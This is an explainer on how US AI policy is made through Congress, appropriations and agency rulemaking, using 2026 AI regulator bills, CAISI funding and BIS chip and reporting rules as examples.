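# Learning legislative procedure, appropriations and agency rulemaking before entering US AI policy

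## What newcomers to US AI policy are advised to learn, and why

The US federal government makes binding AI policy through three procedures. Congress passes laws. It also decides, normally once a year and in separate laws, how much each agency may spend and on what. Federal agencies then write the detailed rules that carry out the laws. People who enter AI policy from machine learning or another technical field usually know far more about AI than about any of these procedures, and career advisers tell them to learn at least the basics early.

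80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, says in its career review *AI policy in the US government* that most government AI jobs call for some mix of subject expertise, relationship-building and "institutional knowledge". The last of these means knowing which agencies do what, who the key staff are, what is politically possible at a given moment, and how bills and rules are made. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people learn a lot of this on the job, but says some grounding beforehand helps a newcomer earn trust and avoid mistakes. The review cites no study for this and gives no example of a procedural mistake, but technical people who have worked with Congress have described a few of their own.

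### Congress, the White House and the agencies

Only Congress can pass binding national laws, and it controls an annual budget of roughly $6 trillion, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a companion guide to where policy gets made. Some of these laws, or statutes, are authorizations, which create or continue a programme or agency and may cap its funding but provide no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated amount for a stated purpose, usually for one fiscal year.

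News coverage can blur the difference between authorizing money and appropriating it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models. Even if the bill became law, CAISI could spend nothing under it until Congress also passed an appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described the bill's aim as authorizing the center's funding, which a reader could easily take to mean that CAISI was about to get money.

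The president signs or vetoes bills, sends Congress a proposed budget, and directs the agencies, often by executive order. About 2,000 people in the White House offices help steer an executive branch of some three million. Their great advantage is speed, since an executive order can take effect overnight. But an order cannot override a statute, and the next president can revoke it.

Agencies carry out statutes partly by writing rules, which are binding requirements. An agency can issue a rule only if a statute gives it the power to do so. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, including those on AI chips, and its rules specify which items the controls cover and where companies may send them.

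Serena Booth, a computer scientist now at Brown University, advised the Democratic side of the Senate Banking Committee during a fellowship. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she calls it a common misconception that AI goes largely unregulated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 doesn't mention AI, but it requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan or offered a worse rate. Booth thinks this effectively rules out decision tools built on deep learning. That is probably too strong, since a lender can pair a complex model with a method for producing reasons, but the lender must still explain its decision.

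Booth also found gaps that only Congress can close. Many banks rent cloud computing and AI models from technology companies. Five of the seven federal financial regulators have the authority to examine and regulate these vendors, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages, does not. A researcher worried about AI in mortgage lending might write to that agency, but the letter would achieve little because Booth's proposed remedy is a change in the statute.

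Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court has since ended it, so the words Congress chooses now matter more. Booth concludes that research in her own field, AI governance, requires an understanding of legislative and regulatory structures, and she has built that into her research agenda.

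### Three proposals for an AI regulator

In 2026 members of Congress put forward three major proposals for a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three have a similar structure: the regulator would set up evaluations of advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and stronger state laws would remain in effect. The proposals differ in who tests the models and how binding the results are.

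| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage in early December 2026 | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (D). Rep. Jay Obernolte (R) co-led the July version but is not on the revision | July version referred to House committees; revised version since published | Independent organisations verify; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Newly introduced in the Senate | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations verify |
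| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; models must meet government-set standards |

The original FRONTIER Act is numbered H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), an entry in an online bill tracker, records that the House referred it on 23 July to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, with no bill number or committee referral. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December, but a discussion draft is released for comment and has no formal standing in the House. All three proposals have little time left because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

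The July version of the FRONTIER Act best shows what would follow if one of these bills passed, because its sponsors issued a summary of each part. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules through notice and comment, the process in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and answers the significant public comments on it. Three of those rulemakings would have 180-day deadlines, including one to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that AI developers must keep and one to govern how the under secretary licenses and oversees independent verifiers.

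Congress would therefore settle some questions in the bill and leave others until after it became law. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers: a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. But the under secretary would later decide what a developer's framework must contain to count as adequate. An engineer with strong views on that question who stopped paying attention when the bill passed would miss the decision he or she knew most about.

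In between, the under secretary would need money for staff able to judge safety frameworks and incident reports, which creating the post does not provide. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from a related worry that the July text did little to set up the office that would do this work.

The other two proposals also depend on later steps. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would have to write the standards that models must meet. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and somebody would have to work out how to measure that growth. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the draft's measures would be delayed 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. They observe that the MONITOR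 Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A statute would still make the requirement more durable, because a later president could drop an administration's practice but could not repeal a law without Congress.

### Learning it the hard way

Kiri Wagstaff had worked on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for almost two decades when she joined the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on a fellowship in 2023. She flew to Washington fifteen days after her interview. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) recalls that she had written research papers and proposals but never a bill, and wondered whether there was a flowchart for the process.

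Her bill, the Consumers LEARN AI Act, required the Secretary of Commerce to develop a national strategy on AI literacy and run a public campaign. She needed a Republican to co-lead it with Kelly, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would consider the bill first. One office turned her down because Kelly did not sit on that committee. Another asked whether she could make the bill cost nothing. The replies were about who could move the bill through committee and where the money would come from, not whether AI literacy was a good idea.

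Kelly and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill in July 2024, but it did not pass. In May 2025 four senators reintroduced it under a new name, merged with a similar bill. The new version dropped the national strategy and appropriated no funds. Two months later it was awaiting action by the Commerce Committee.

Wagstaff concluded that Congress is eager for technical expertise and that individuals can have a large influence. She advises experts to write a one-page brief and, if possible, deliver it in person. Her experience supports both halves of the 80,000 Hours advice. She got a bill introduced within a year despite starting without the grounding, but she had a legislative director and a general counsel nearby to help her.

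An outsider has no such colleagues. In May and June 2023, a policy worker at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, arranged mostly through cold emails. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a discussion of how the meetings went between hath and the policy worker, who uses the pen name Orpheus. Orpheus had little policy experience and prepared by reading books about Congress, questioning people who had dealt with policymakers, and rehearsing meetings with them.

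Staff were more open to talk of extinction risk than Orpheus had expected, but many of them wanted draft legislation, and Orpheus had none to give them. Orpheus was promoting a licensing regime for advanced AI and had been writing it up, at more than 20 pages, for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. This Commerce Department agency had issued a request for information on AI accountability, which asks for public views but doesn't propose a rule. The agency had no power to license AI developers, so a licensing regime would need a statute, and it was natural for staff to ask for bill text. Next time, Orpheus would bring a short draft bill and a printed one-page summary, and would write a much shorter response to the agency.

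These are the recollections of three people who all managed to enter AI policy. Nobody has compared them with similar newcomers who had studied procedure first. Still, Wagstaff and Orpheus ran into difficulties that they could have anticipated after a few days' reading.

### Does procedure matter much next to trust?

The main objection to the advice is that procedure is the easy part, and that outcomes depend on trust, relationships and the attention of overworked staff. A congressional office cannot check most of the technical claims it receives, so it has to judge the people making them by whether they have been reliable before, who backs them, and which allies or donors would object. On this view, knowing every step a bill goes through is of little use to a newcomer whom nobody in Washington knows.

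There is good support for focusing on relationships, including from people who recommend learning procedure. 80,000 Hours singles out relationship-building as the skill to stress because politicians rely heavily on people they trust. Orpheus guessed that most of the value of two months of meetings came from finding out which staff were allies and starting to get to know them. Only about four of the people Orpheus met cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation.

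The 2025 fight over state AI laws supports the same conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz wanted that summer's budget bill to include a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican known for her work on children's online safety, agreed to a five-year compromise, then abandoned it after child-safety advocates objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Arguments about the merits had been circulating for weeks, but the result changed because groups Blackburn had reason to listen to pressured her on an issue central to her work.

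But those groups also had to know that the provision was part of a budget bill about to reach a vote, that Blackburn was the one whose position could change, and that they should attack the wording of the compromise. The best reply to the objection is that newcomers who understand procedure can work out whom to approach, when, and what to ask for, even though that knowledge doesn't earn them trust.

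The FRONTIER Act offered a chance of this kind. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, was pushing for a September markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. He also wanted to add language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A containment researcher who read and understood that report would have known to send Subramanyam's office a paragraph of usable text before the markup. The researcher might also have tried the staff of the Energy and Commerce Committee. Personal office staff work for one member on many subjects, while committee staff work for the majority or minority on the committee's subjects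 and tend to do more of the drafting.

Knowing procedure can also keep newcomers from wasting scarce goodwill on the wrong request. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so most policy changes become law as part of must-pass bills such as the annual defense authorization. A staff member who is asked to support a stand-alone AI bill may reasonably ask what it could be attached to, and it helps to have an answer ready. Knowing this in advance helps more when events move fast. As 80,000 Hours points out, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left little time for anyone to start learning how Congress works.

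The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, when its text is easier to change. When the sponsors published their outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quoted Beyer as still seeking input on the text from experts, "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". Now that the draft is public, an evaluation specialist who thinks one of its definitions is wrong can send the three offices a page with better wording. It would be too early to send that page to the Commerce Department, whose officials do not yet have the powers it discusses.

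## How to follow a bill and its funding through Congress

A bill becomes law once the House and Senate pass identical text and the president signs it. At each earlier step, a different small group of people can change the bill or stop it.

### From draft to markup

Staff in a member's or committee's office decide what a bill should do, and lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn that into statutory language. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June, still has blanks for a bill number and a committee name. Sponsors can change a draft at this stage without a vote. An engineer can help most here by checking definitions, for instance whether a threshold on training compute would also cover fine-tuned copies of a model.

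Any member can introduce a bill. The presiding officer then refers it to committee by subject, on the advice of the chamber's parliamentarian. In the House, a bill that covers several subjects often goes to several committees, and each can hold it up. The Senate normally refers a bill to only one committee. The drafters' choice of subject therefore affects which committees review the bill.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
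|---|---|---|
| AI standards, CAISI, research | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Regulation of AI companies, limits on state laws | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Export controls on AI chips | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Copyright, liability | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
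| The government's own use of AI | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Money for all of these | Appropriations | Appropriations |

The committee chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing, and most bills never get one. When a hearing is held, outsiders can suggest questions for members to ask. Schuman and Dayton (2026), in *The Appropriations Playbook*, a guide for advocates, recommend giving a friendly congressional office one or two short questions well before the hearing. Afterward, members can send agencies further questions in writing, and the answers go into the published record. The guide is about budget hearings, but the advice works equally well for hearings on AI bills.

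Much of the bargaining happens before the markup. The House Science Committee took up Obernolte's bill on CAISI on 25 June 2026. Roll Call reported that he offered one amendment to raise the center's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and another to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee approved the bill unanimously. At the same session, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a different bill, on data centers, if she offered her amendment to it, and she did not offer it.

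An expert who wants a bill changed at markup should send the proposed wording to both parties' committee staff a week or two beforehand. For the CAISI bill, a defensible estimate of how many evaluators the center needs would have been more useful than another letter about why evaluation matters.

### The floor, and agreement between the chambers

For uncontroversial bills, House leaders use a shortcut called suspension of the rules, which allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Most contested bills go first to the House Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The committee decides how long the House will debate and which amendments members may offer. Someone who missed the markup can still ask a member to file an amendment with the Rules Committee, but on major bills it often allows few or none.

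Ending debate in the Senate and moving to a vote usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a contested AI bill needs support from both parties. Minor bills can pass by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If one does, it helps to find out what that senator objects to and suggest wording that addresses it.

The two chambers then have to agree on one text. Formal conference committees have become rare, so committee leaders usually negotiate in private, and their staff do most of the work. An outsider can still explain how the two chambers' versions of a clause would differ in practice. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

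Few bills become law. House members alone had introduced nearly 10,000 bills by July 2026, judging by the FRONTIER Act's number, H.R. 9925. The January 2026 act that funded CAISI, Public Law 119-74, was only the 74th law of the 119th Congress, which had begun a year earlier. The previous Congress enacted 274 laws in two years, out of more than 15,000 bills. These counts understate what Congress enacts, because the text of many failed bills becomes law inside other bills.

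Unless it passes first, Obernolte's CAISI bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as will all other pending bills. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms will also shift power over committees. The majority party in a chamber chairs all its committees, decides which bills get hearings and hires most of the committee staff. When control of a chamber changes, a contact on the majority staff in December may be on the minority staff, or out of a job, in January.

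### Why AI provisions need a must-pass bill

Congress expects to enact its must-pass bills every year, so these bills already have floor time and enough votes. A senator who dislikes one AI provision in the defense authorization has to decide whether blocking it is worth holding up soldiers' pay. The National AI Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, had not advanced as a standalone bill but became law in January 2021 as part of the defense authorization.

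Funding bills can carry extra provisions too. In August 2026, Senate appropriators agreed on a stopgap funding bill that went beyond the House version by adding White House requests and blocking a change to federal grant rules, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). Senator Patty Murray, the committee's top Democrat, regretted that the bill left out limits on "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress acts.

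The leaders of the committee that handles a must-pass bill decide what else goes into it. They usually want the committee with jurisdiction over an addition to agree. For a CAISI provision in the defense bill, that means the Armed Services leaders have to accept it and the Science and Commerce leaders must not object. An outsider who wants the provision included therefore needs to speak to Science and Commerce staff as well as Armed Services staff.

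### The moratorium on state AI laws

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium had little hope of finding 60 votes in the Senate, so they put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which carries out the tax and spending targets in a budget resolution. Senate rules limit debate on such a bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium in its part of the bill. The moratorium barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and automated decision systems. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May 2025 by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards she had not known the moratorium was there.

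The Senate also has the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. Overcoming a valid objection takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws wouldn't change federal spending or revenue, so Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on grants. States enforcing AI laws would lose access to federal broadband money. After further talks with the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the rule, he tied the condition to a new $500 million fund.

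This got the moratorium past the parliamentarian but weakened it, because a state that cared more about its AI law than its share of $500 million could turn down the money. Opponents argued, however, that the wording also endangered the much larger existing broadband programme. Senators can also offer unlimited amendments to a reconciliation bill once debate ends, so any of them could force a vote on removing the moratorium. Blackburn did so on 1 July, after her compromise with Cruz collapsed. The Senate voted 99–1 for removal, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed. The moratorium had more support than that vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

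House Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense authorization bill and gave up in early December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considers onerous. Such an order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws. The next attempt was ordinary legislation, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, which would override many state AI laws. The regulator proposals that followed would leave stronger state laws in place. People who followed only the 99–1 vote could easily have missed these later efforts.

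### Authorizations and appropriations

Obernolte's CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but the center could not spend any of it until Congress appropriated the money. An agency can also receive money without an authorization. CAISI has no statute of its own, yet Congress funded it in fiscal 2026. *What is Appropriations?*, a primer from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, explains that the requirement to authorize first is an internal rule of Congress, and that a program can continue without authorization as long as Congress keeps funding it.

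About a third of federal spending goes through twelve annual appropriations bills. The rest, including Social Security, continues under permanent law. Each bill has its own subcommittee in each chamber. The Commerce, Justice and Science bill funds CAISI through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also funds BIS and the National Science Foundation.

Each subcommittee gets a fixed total to divide, so more money for CAISI means less for something else in the same bill. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, gives the total for the Senate's fiscal 2027 version as $81.1 billion, which also has to cover the FBI and NASA. House request forms often include a question about which item should shrink to pay for an increase, and Schuman and Dayton advise having an answer ready.

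They also rank the members worth persuading. The chair and ranking member of the subcommittee come first, and for big items those of the full committee matter equally. Other subcommittee members come next, then the rest of the committee. Members outside the committee have very little influence, even if they sponsor the leading AI bills. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an April letter requesting full funding for NIST's AI work, is addressed to the leaders in this top group, Chair Cole and Ranking Member DeLauro of the full House committee and Chair Rogers and Ranking Member Meng of the subcommittee.

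An appropriations bill usually gives a large sum to a broad account. More detailed instructions are in report language, meaning the committee reports and the explanatory statement that accompany the bill. For fiscal 2026, the explanatory statement directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. The first figure is a minimum and the second a maximum, so NIST could have followed the instruction while giving CAISI much less than $10 million. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the money, mistakenly described the $55 million as "up to".

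Report language is not law, but agencies generally follow it because appropriators can write the same instruction into next year's bill. The explanatory statement also determines which instructions from earlier committee reports still apply. The statement for another set of fiscal 2026 bills, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives language in the House committee's report the same weight as its own unless the statement says otherwise. An advocate therefore has to read the committee reports as well. Schuman and Dayton warn that the Trump administration has told agencies to give report language lower priority. An important instruction, such as a ban on spending money for some purpose, is safer in the bill itself.

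### The calendar, and what happened in 2026

The fiscal year starts on 1 October. By law, the president should send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February. In a typical year, members of Congress then send their own requests to the appropriations subcommittees by late February or March. House subcommittees usually start marking up their bills in April, and the Senate follows in early summer. An outsider needs a member to submit the request, which means approaching offices in January or early February with the exact dollar amount or wording they want. Deadlines vary by year and subcommittee, and members' offices set earlier ones to give staff time to sort requests.

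Congress rarely passes all its annual appropriations bills by the deadline. According to COSSA, it last did so in 1996. When it misses the deadline, it needs a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level. Without one, much of the government shuts down.

The fiscal 2027 cycle ran later than usual. The administration published its detailed request for NIST in April 2026. The House committee approved the Commerce, Justice and Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). The Senate committee waited until after the elections to release its text, on 12 November. By then the fiscal year was six weeks old, and agencies were running on a continuing resolution that Trump had signed on 2 September.

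That resolution expires on 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, said he had heard of no plan except another resolution lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House has suggested 31 March.

A continuing resolution delays funding increases. The current one also bars agencies from starting new programmes unless it makes an exception, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains. If one of the 2026 proposals for an AI regulator had passed in the autumn without money of its own, the new office would probably have had to wait. Party leaders and the top appropriators decide on exceptions, known as anomalies, and a newcomer has little chance of getting one.

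### CAISI's money, year by year

The figures for NIST as a whole moved a great deal between the request and the final law.

| NIST total | President's request | House | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | About $832 million | $1.28 billion (subcommittee) | $1.605 billion | $1.847 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 | $854 million | At least $900 million (committee) | $1.1 billion | Not settled |

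A president's budget request is a poor forecast of what Congress will do, particularly when it proposes deep cuts. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, but a House subcommittee raised it by nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved more than the House subcommittee, and the final law provided more still. The same happened across the whole Commerce, Justice and Science bill. The request was 18 percent below the previous year's funding, while the Senate committee's bill was slightly above it, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (2026).

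The final total for 2026 can also mislead, because it includes earmarks, which are one-time projects picked by members of Congress. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, puts NIST's earmarks at about $663 million. NIST's total was 60 percent higher than the year before, but without the earmarks it was $1.184 billion, an increase of about 2 percent. Very little of the added money could have gone to hiring people to test AI models.

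For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by more than half but raising CAISI's to $27 million, an increase of about $16 million. Most of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The request also included 34 new staff positions for AI work. It exceeds the $20 million a year that Obernolte's bill would authorize, but Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. While the continuing resolution lasts, though, CAISI has to operate at roughly its fiscal 2026 funding level.

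The House bill for fiscal 2027 gives NIST $725 million for research and $175 million for a programme that helps small manufacturers, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That total is within about $200 million of the Senate's. The Senate committee's public summary gives no figure for CAISI. Anyone who first took an interest when that text came out in November had missed the year's request period by at least six months. They could then only ask the negotiators to protect a specific sentence or amount, preferably one already in either chamber's bill or report, because provisions that neither chamber has included are very hard to add by then.

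If Rounds is right about the timing, the next Congress will settle fiscal 2027 appropriations in February or March, with new committee leaders wherever control has changed. Congressional offices will be collecting requests for fiscal 2028 at the same time. Someone who wants CAISI to have more evaluators would then need two short documents, one defending an existing 2027 funding figure and one proposing a figure for 2028. They should send the second to an appropriator's office in January.

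## How to follow and comment on an agency rule

Section 553 of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act (APA) makes notice and comment the default way for an agency to write a rule. BIS began that process in September 2024 by proposing to require AI developers to report on their largest models and computing clusters. But in January 2025 it issued the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of AI chips and model weights worldwide, and asked for comments only afterwards.

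### From statute to final rule

An agency has to cite its legal authority when it proposes a rule. In the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, BIS cited the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to use this existing statutory power on AI developers.

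The Unified Agenda often gives the first public sign of a rule. According to the *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), it lists the actions that agencies have under development or review over the next 12 months. Each entry has a regulation identifier number (RIN), which readers can also use to find the rule at later stages. But the agenda has become a poor early warning. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that the spring 2025 edition came out months late and that the next two had not appeared by mid-2026.

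Significant rules then go to OIRA, the White House office that reviews them before publication, first as proposals and again in final form. OIRA checks that the rule fits the president's policies and asks other agencies for their views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must also weigh its costs and benefits. Reviews typically take about two and a half months (Crews, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, 2026). OIRA's online record for each rule, *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review*, has a link for requesting a meeting and a list of the meetings already held. Outsiders usually can't see the draft at this stage, so they must argue from what they know of the agency's plans.

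BIS published its reporting proposal on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Thirty days is common and is also the Defense Production Act's own minimum, although a 2011 executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2011), tells agencies to allow at least 60 days in general. Under the proposal, a company would have notified BIS every quarter if it planned either of two things within six months:

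- to train a model using more than 10^26 computational operations
- to acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS would then have sent companies questions about safety tests, cybersecurity and who held the model weights, and given them 30 days to answer. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It welcomed comments on the whole rule, particularly on the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive data, and the thresholds.

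Comments go into a docket, the public file for a rule, usually on the website Regulations.gov. The agency reads them and may revise its text. It then publishes the final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments, and generally has to wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and BIS issued no final rule on the reporting proposal. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later administration could propose something similar without asking Congress for new powers.

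### What Trump's executive orders changed

The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the basic order on OIRA review, which dates from 1993, remains in force. Trump added to it in January 2025 with Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they issue a new one. The order exempts rules whose main benefit is national security. BIS has used that exemption for chip exports, but it would be harder to claim for a consumer-protection rule on AI.

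Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, February 2025) extends OIRA review to independent agencies, which had issued rules without it. Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now submit its rules and guidance so that OIRA can decide which are significant. For AI, the order matters most at the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, where anyone following a rule now has to track the White House review as well.

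OMB has also told OIRA to finish reviewing deregulatory actions within 28 days, or 14 for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face, and encouraged agencies to skip public comment on repeals, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. These instructions bind agencies but do not amend the APA, so a court can still reject a repeal if the agency had no legal ground for skipping comment.

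### Review by Congress and the courts

The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send a rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has a limited period to pass a resolution overturning the rule under fast-track procedures that avoid the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. The president can veto the resolution, so the risk is mostly to rules that an outgoing administration leaves behind.

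Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary and capricious". Under the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), an agency fails this last test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives reasons that contradict the evidence. The judge does not decide whether a different rule would have been better. Comments get most of their legal force from this test. If a commenter shows that a compute threshold would miss the models it was meant to catch, and the agency finalizes it without responding, a challenger can argue in court that the failure to respond makes the rule arbitrary.

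The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so commenters should have been able to anticipate the change. BIS had asked about its 10^26 threshold, so it could probably have finalized 10^25 or 10^27. If it had instead required a licence to train a model above the threshold, it would almost certainly have needed a new proposal and another comment period, because nobody reading a proposed reporting rule would have known to comment on licensing.

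*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the June 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended Chevron deference, requires judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. They may find the agency's reading persuasive but do not have to accept it. Suppose BIS had finalized its reporting rule and a developer had sued, arguing that a power to study the industrial base does not cover permanent quarterly reporting. BIS would have had to convince the judge that its reading of the statute was the best one.

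*Loper Bright* did not change the arbitrary-and-capricious test, so courts still give agencies considerable leeway on technical judgments. Congress can also still expressly delegate a decision to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act would for the contents of safety frameworks. A court would then mainly check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

### When an agency can skip the comment period

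Some documents in the Federal Register look much alike but have very different legal effects.

| Document | Binding when published? | What happens to comments |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | No | The agency need not respond |
| Proposed rule | No | The agency must answer significant ones in the final rule |
| Interim final rule | Yes, often at once | The agency takes them afterwards and may revise the rule |
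| Final rule under an exemption | Yes | Often there is no comment period |
| Guidance | No | The agency may invite them |

A request for information comes before a proposed rule, though a proposal may never follow. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI. A response can put an idea in front of officials early, but they can ignore it without legal risk.

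Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. It is exempt from notice and comment because it isn't supposed to create new obligations. Companies often follow it anyway, since the agency that wrote it also decides whom to investigate.

An agency can also go straight to a final rule if it finds "good cause", meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish the finding with brief reasons, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) explains. The Federal Register (2026) for 15 January has an example where a comment period would have served little purpose. The Commerce Department repealed parts of an old regulation on using official mail to help find missing children, including a section that named a contact person who had since died.

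The next rule on the same page let BIS consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents to China case by case, whereas BIS had previously presumed it would refuse them. BIS took no comments on this rule either, and it did not need good cause to skip them, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control rules from section 553. The APA also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, at the start of section 553 in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, but under the 2018 law BIS does not have to argue over whether a particular chip rule qualifies.

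The exemption makes practical sense because buyers could stockpile chips if BIS announced a control months ahead, and because some of the evidence behind the control is classified. But it also means BIS can issue a binding rule that contains a technical mistake before any outside engineer has seen the text. The 2018 law also rules out most court review under the APA, so an exporter generally cannot challenge a chip rule as arbitrary and capricious.

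### How the AI diffusion rule ended

| | Reporting proposal | AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 September 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Form | Proposed rule | Interim final rule |
| Authority | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
| Comment period | 30 days, to 11 October 2024 | 120 days, to 15 May 2025 |
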